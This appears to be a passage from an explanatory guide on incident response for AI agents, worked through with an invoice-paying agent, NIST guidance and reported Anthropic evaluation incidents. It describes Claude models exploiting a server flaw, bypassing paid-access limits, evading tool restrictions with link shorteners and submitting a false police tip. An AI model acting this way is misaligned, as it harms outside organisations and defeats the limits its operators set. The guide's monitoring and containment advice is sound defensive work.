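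If the agent takes 40 steps per invoice, it makes up to 16,000 tool calls a day. Nobody will read them all, so the company needs alarms for the few worth reading, such as those involving a refused payment, a new destination or an unfamiliar tool.

Detailed logs create privacy risks. A full record of the agent's prompts contains suppliers' emails and bank details, which a thief could steal from the log as well as from the original systems. The logs also record how long each clerk spent on each approval. These figures help the company check whether the approval step works, but a manager could also use them to rank employees. In some countries, an employer must consult staff representatives before collecting such data.

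Deleting logs early protects privacy but can destroy the only evidence of an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. If the logs had expired after 90 days, Anthropic might never have found it.

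The accounts department could keep the four linked entries for as long as it keeps the invoices, and the full prompts for 90 days with access limited to investigators. Suppliers usually complain about missing money within weeks, so 90 days would cover most disputed payments, but not a slow data leak discovered after six months.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials

Stopping an agent means ending the loop in its harness so that the model makes no more requests. Revoking a credential means that other systems no longer accept it. The harm can continue if only one of these steps is taken.

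If staff stop the agent but don't revoke its credentials, anyone who has copied a credential can still use it, and so can a sub-agent or a second copy of the agent that staff didn't know about. If they revoke the credentials but leave the agent running, it still holds whatever data it has read and may send that data out through a tool that needs no login, or find another credential. Some systems check whether a token has expired but not whether it has been revoked, so a revoked token may work until it expires. For the invoice agent that is five minutes at most, which is one reason to issue short-lived credentials.

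For a suspected wrong payment, staff could work in this order:

1. Block all payments from the agent's identity in the payment system. This works even if nobody knows how many copies are running.
2. Stop every copy and sub-agent, along with any scheduler that would restart them. Save the logs and working files before anyone cleans up.
3. Revoke the current credentials, the task tokens, and the long-lived secret that the harness uses to get new ones.
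4. Cancel any payments still waiting to go out, and ask the bank to recall those already sent.
5. Search the other systems the agent could reach for further effects, such as altered supplier records.

A rehearsal shows how long this takes. At 50 invoices an hour, a 12-minute delay between the alarm and the first step allows ten more payments, or $50,000 if each is for the maximum. Stopping the agent for an hour on a false alarm only delays about 50 invoices, so any clerk should be able to order a stop without asking a manager. Some other jobs need a safe stopping point. For example, stopping an agent without warning when it is halfway through moving the supplier records to a new database might leave both copies unusable.

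Many companies will have to add these steps to plans written for ordinary cyberattacks. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes in *Thought for the week* (2026) that few organisations have updated their incident plans for AI. He recommends the Coalition for Secure AI's response framework as a starting point.

### The ten practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is the US government's main guidance on incidents that agents cause themselves. Its ten voluntary practices fall into five stages, and a company could apply most of them to an invoice agent:

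| Stage | Practices | A possible version for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff | A payment cap, a way to stop every copy, and a rehearsal |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Alarms on refused payments and new tools, each of which staff trigger on purpose to test it |
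| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down the unwanted activity | Saved logs, blocked payments and revoked credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | A repeat of the tests for the control that failed and for similar ones |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | A call to each affected supplier, a check of legal reporting duties, and a published account if others could learn from it |

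Under the first practice, the agencies advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They recommend single-use computing environments, a short list of permitted network destinations, and a policy that specifies responses to particular scenarios and lets software carry them out. The second practice includes drills, criteria for judging severity, and a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The agencies leave severity scores to future work, so two companies may rate the same incident differently.

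Johnson reports that the guidance also asks executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. This supports the seventh practice, because the people running a paused project usually want to restart it. OpenAI had resumed its evaluations only days before the Hugging Face break-in.

A control incident is one that neither the operator nor an attacker directs. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised contact with outsiders. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the invoice agent tried to renew the document-signing subscription and the payment system refused, the attempt could count as a near-miss. It would be worth recording, because the next attempt might take a form that the payment system doesn't catch.

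Actions caused by prompt injection therefore don't count as control incidents. This distinction is useful for research, since a deceived agent and one that exceeds its task unprompted need different remedies. It is less useful during an emergency. When an agent sends $5,000 to an unknown account, the clerk can't tell whether it obeyed a planted email or made its own mistake, and has to block payments first either way. A company should therefore respond to both with the same procedure and classify the incident afterwards.

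Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the guidance, which is mainly for developers, emphasises unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. An accounts department can ignore some of it, such as the advice on stopping agents from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims exposed. The criticism is partly fair. The eighth practice and the reporting channel for outsiders both concern the people an agent harms. But all ten practices are voluntary, so a victim can't insist on a prompt warning. The guidance is also written for whoever runs the agent, so it offers little help to an organisation that receives a false message from somebody else's agent.

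More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May. According to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and clarifying what developers, deployers and users must each do.

### Anthropic's agents on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching webpages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

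Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used it to get the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

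Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact and that, as far as it knows, none involved customers' data. Outsiders can't easily check this assessment because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some technical details, partly at the organisations' request.

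The Philadelphia case had a different cause. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

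The model's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal details, purchases and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general. A list of forbidden actions permits anything its writer forgot. If the instructions had listed allowed actions instead, the tip form would have been excluded unless someone had added it. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change.

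The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it for investigation. A more convincing tip might have taken up detectives' time or reached a grieving family.

### Which alarm would have shortened the delay

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted the form. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates the notification to 7 October, nine days later. Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. On either date, nearly nine-tenths of the delay came before anyone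 at Anthropic knew about the tip.

A gateway that held every form submission to an outside website could have prevented the tip. Browsers usually send a completed form as a POST request, which a gateway can recognise without judging the content. The rule would miss sites that send forms in other ways, and it would hold many harmless searches and logins. It would have stopped much of the work in this evaluation, since the task was to try things on webpages. Using copies of the pages on an isolated server would have let that work continue.

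If Anthropic wanted to keep using live sites, a daily list of every site that had received a form could have cut the 72 days to one or two. Software could put police, government and medical sites at the top, and a person could read those entries in a few minutes. The list would need only the time, destination, submitted text and task number, which an ordinary action log should contain.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That software was designed for a different danger and would probably have missed the tip, because the model in Philadelphia hadn't escaped from anything and its task required internet access.

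Searching old logs has the same weakness. After the July incidents, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests but missed some that also had internet access, so it found the January case late. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Simple software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that this search had found no other cases as severe as the four it already knew about. Nineteen days later it discovered the police tip, which it considers much less severe. The tip was a false statement on a public form, which a search for break-ins can't be expected to find.

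Anthropic needed no new technology to act faster in the nine days after the discovery. It could have sent the police a short warning on 28 September and the full findings later. The invoice agent's owner should do the same for suppliers, because a supplier who learns of a possible leak on the first day can watch the affected account while the investigation continues.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The company also built tools that, in testing, blocked all the cases it described. This test was necessary but easy, because the developers already knew what to block. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that works on AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's openness but told TechCrunch that the incidents show the need for independent verification.

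### When the email tool gains a "send" function

The approved invoice agent can read the company's mailbox but can't send anything from it. Suppose the vendor of the email tool adds a "send" function in a routine update at 2 a.m. The company compares tool lists every night at 1 a.m., so it won't find the change for another 23 hours.

At 8:20 a.m. the agent receives an invoice without an order number. The model now has a "send" function in its list of tools, so it tries to email the supplier for it. The gateway allows only the actions in the approved record, so it blocks the call. This sets off an alarm, and the security employee on duty phones the agent's owner in accounts.

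The attempted email was harmless and even helpful, but the same function could carry bank details to a fraudster or promise a supplier early payment. As an uninstructed attempt to contact an outsider, it would probably be a near-miss under the agencies' definition. Before anyone decides what to do about the new function, staff have a few things to check:

1. The security employee searches the mail server's own records for anything the agent sent after 2 a.m. The gateway's log isn't enough, because a message might have taken another route.
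2. The employee checks whether the update also widened the agent's mailbox credential. If an administrator had clicked "accept" on a request for more access, the mail server would no longer refuse to send the agent's messages, and the gateway would be the only barrier. The employee restores the read-only credential.
3. The owner returns the agent to the preparation stage, because an update that added one function may have altered others. Clerks release the payments while the automatic tests run.

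If the company doesn't want the agent to send email, the vendor can disable the function or the company can go back to the previous version. An automatic check then confirms that the tool list matches the approved record, and the agent can resume paying invoices the same morning.

If the accounts department wants to keep the function, the agent needs a full review, since it has gained a consequential action. A fifth tool raises the number of ordered pairs of tools from 16 to 25, so the reviewer has nine new pairs to examine. The most dangerous is reading an email and then sending one, because an outsider's email could influence what the agent sends out of the company. Reading a supplier's record and then sending an email could disclose bank details.

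Software outside the model could reduce both risks by filling in a fixed message that asks for an order number, with no attachments or free text. It could take the address from a field in the supplier's record that only staff can edit. A tester would then replace the model with a program that tries to email bank details to a stranger, and the gateway should refuse every attempt. The finance director has to approve the new version before the agent sends any emails. Until then, the agent can pay invoices as before, and a clerk can write to suppliers about missing order numbers.
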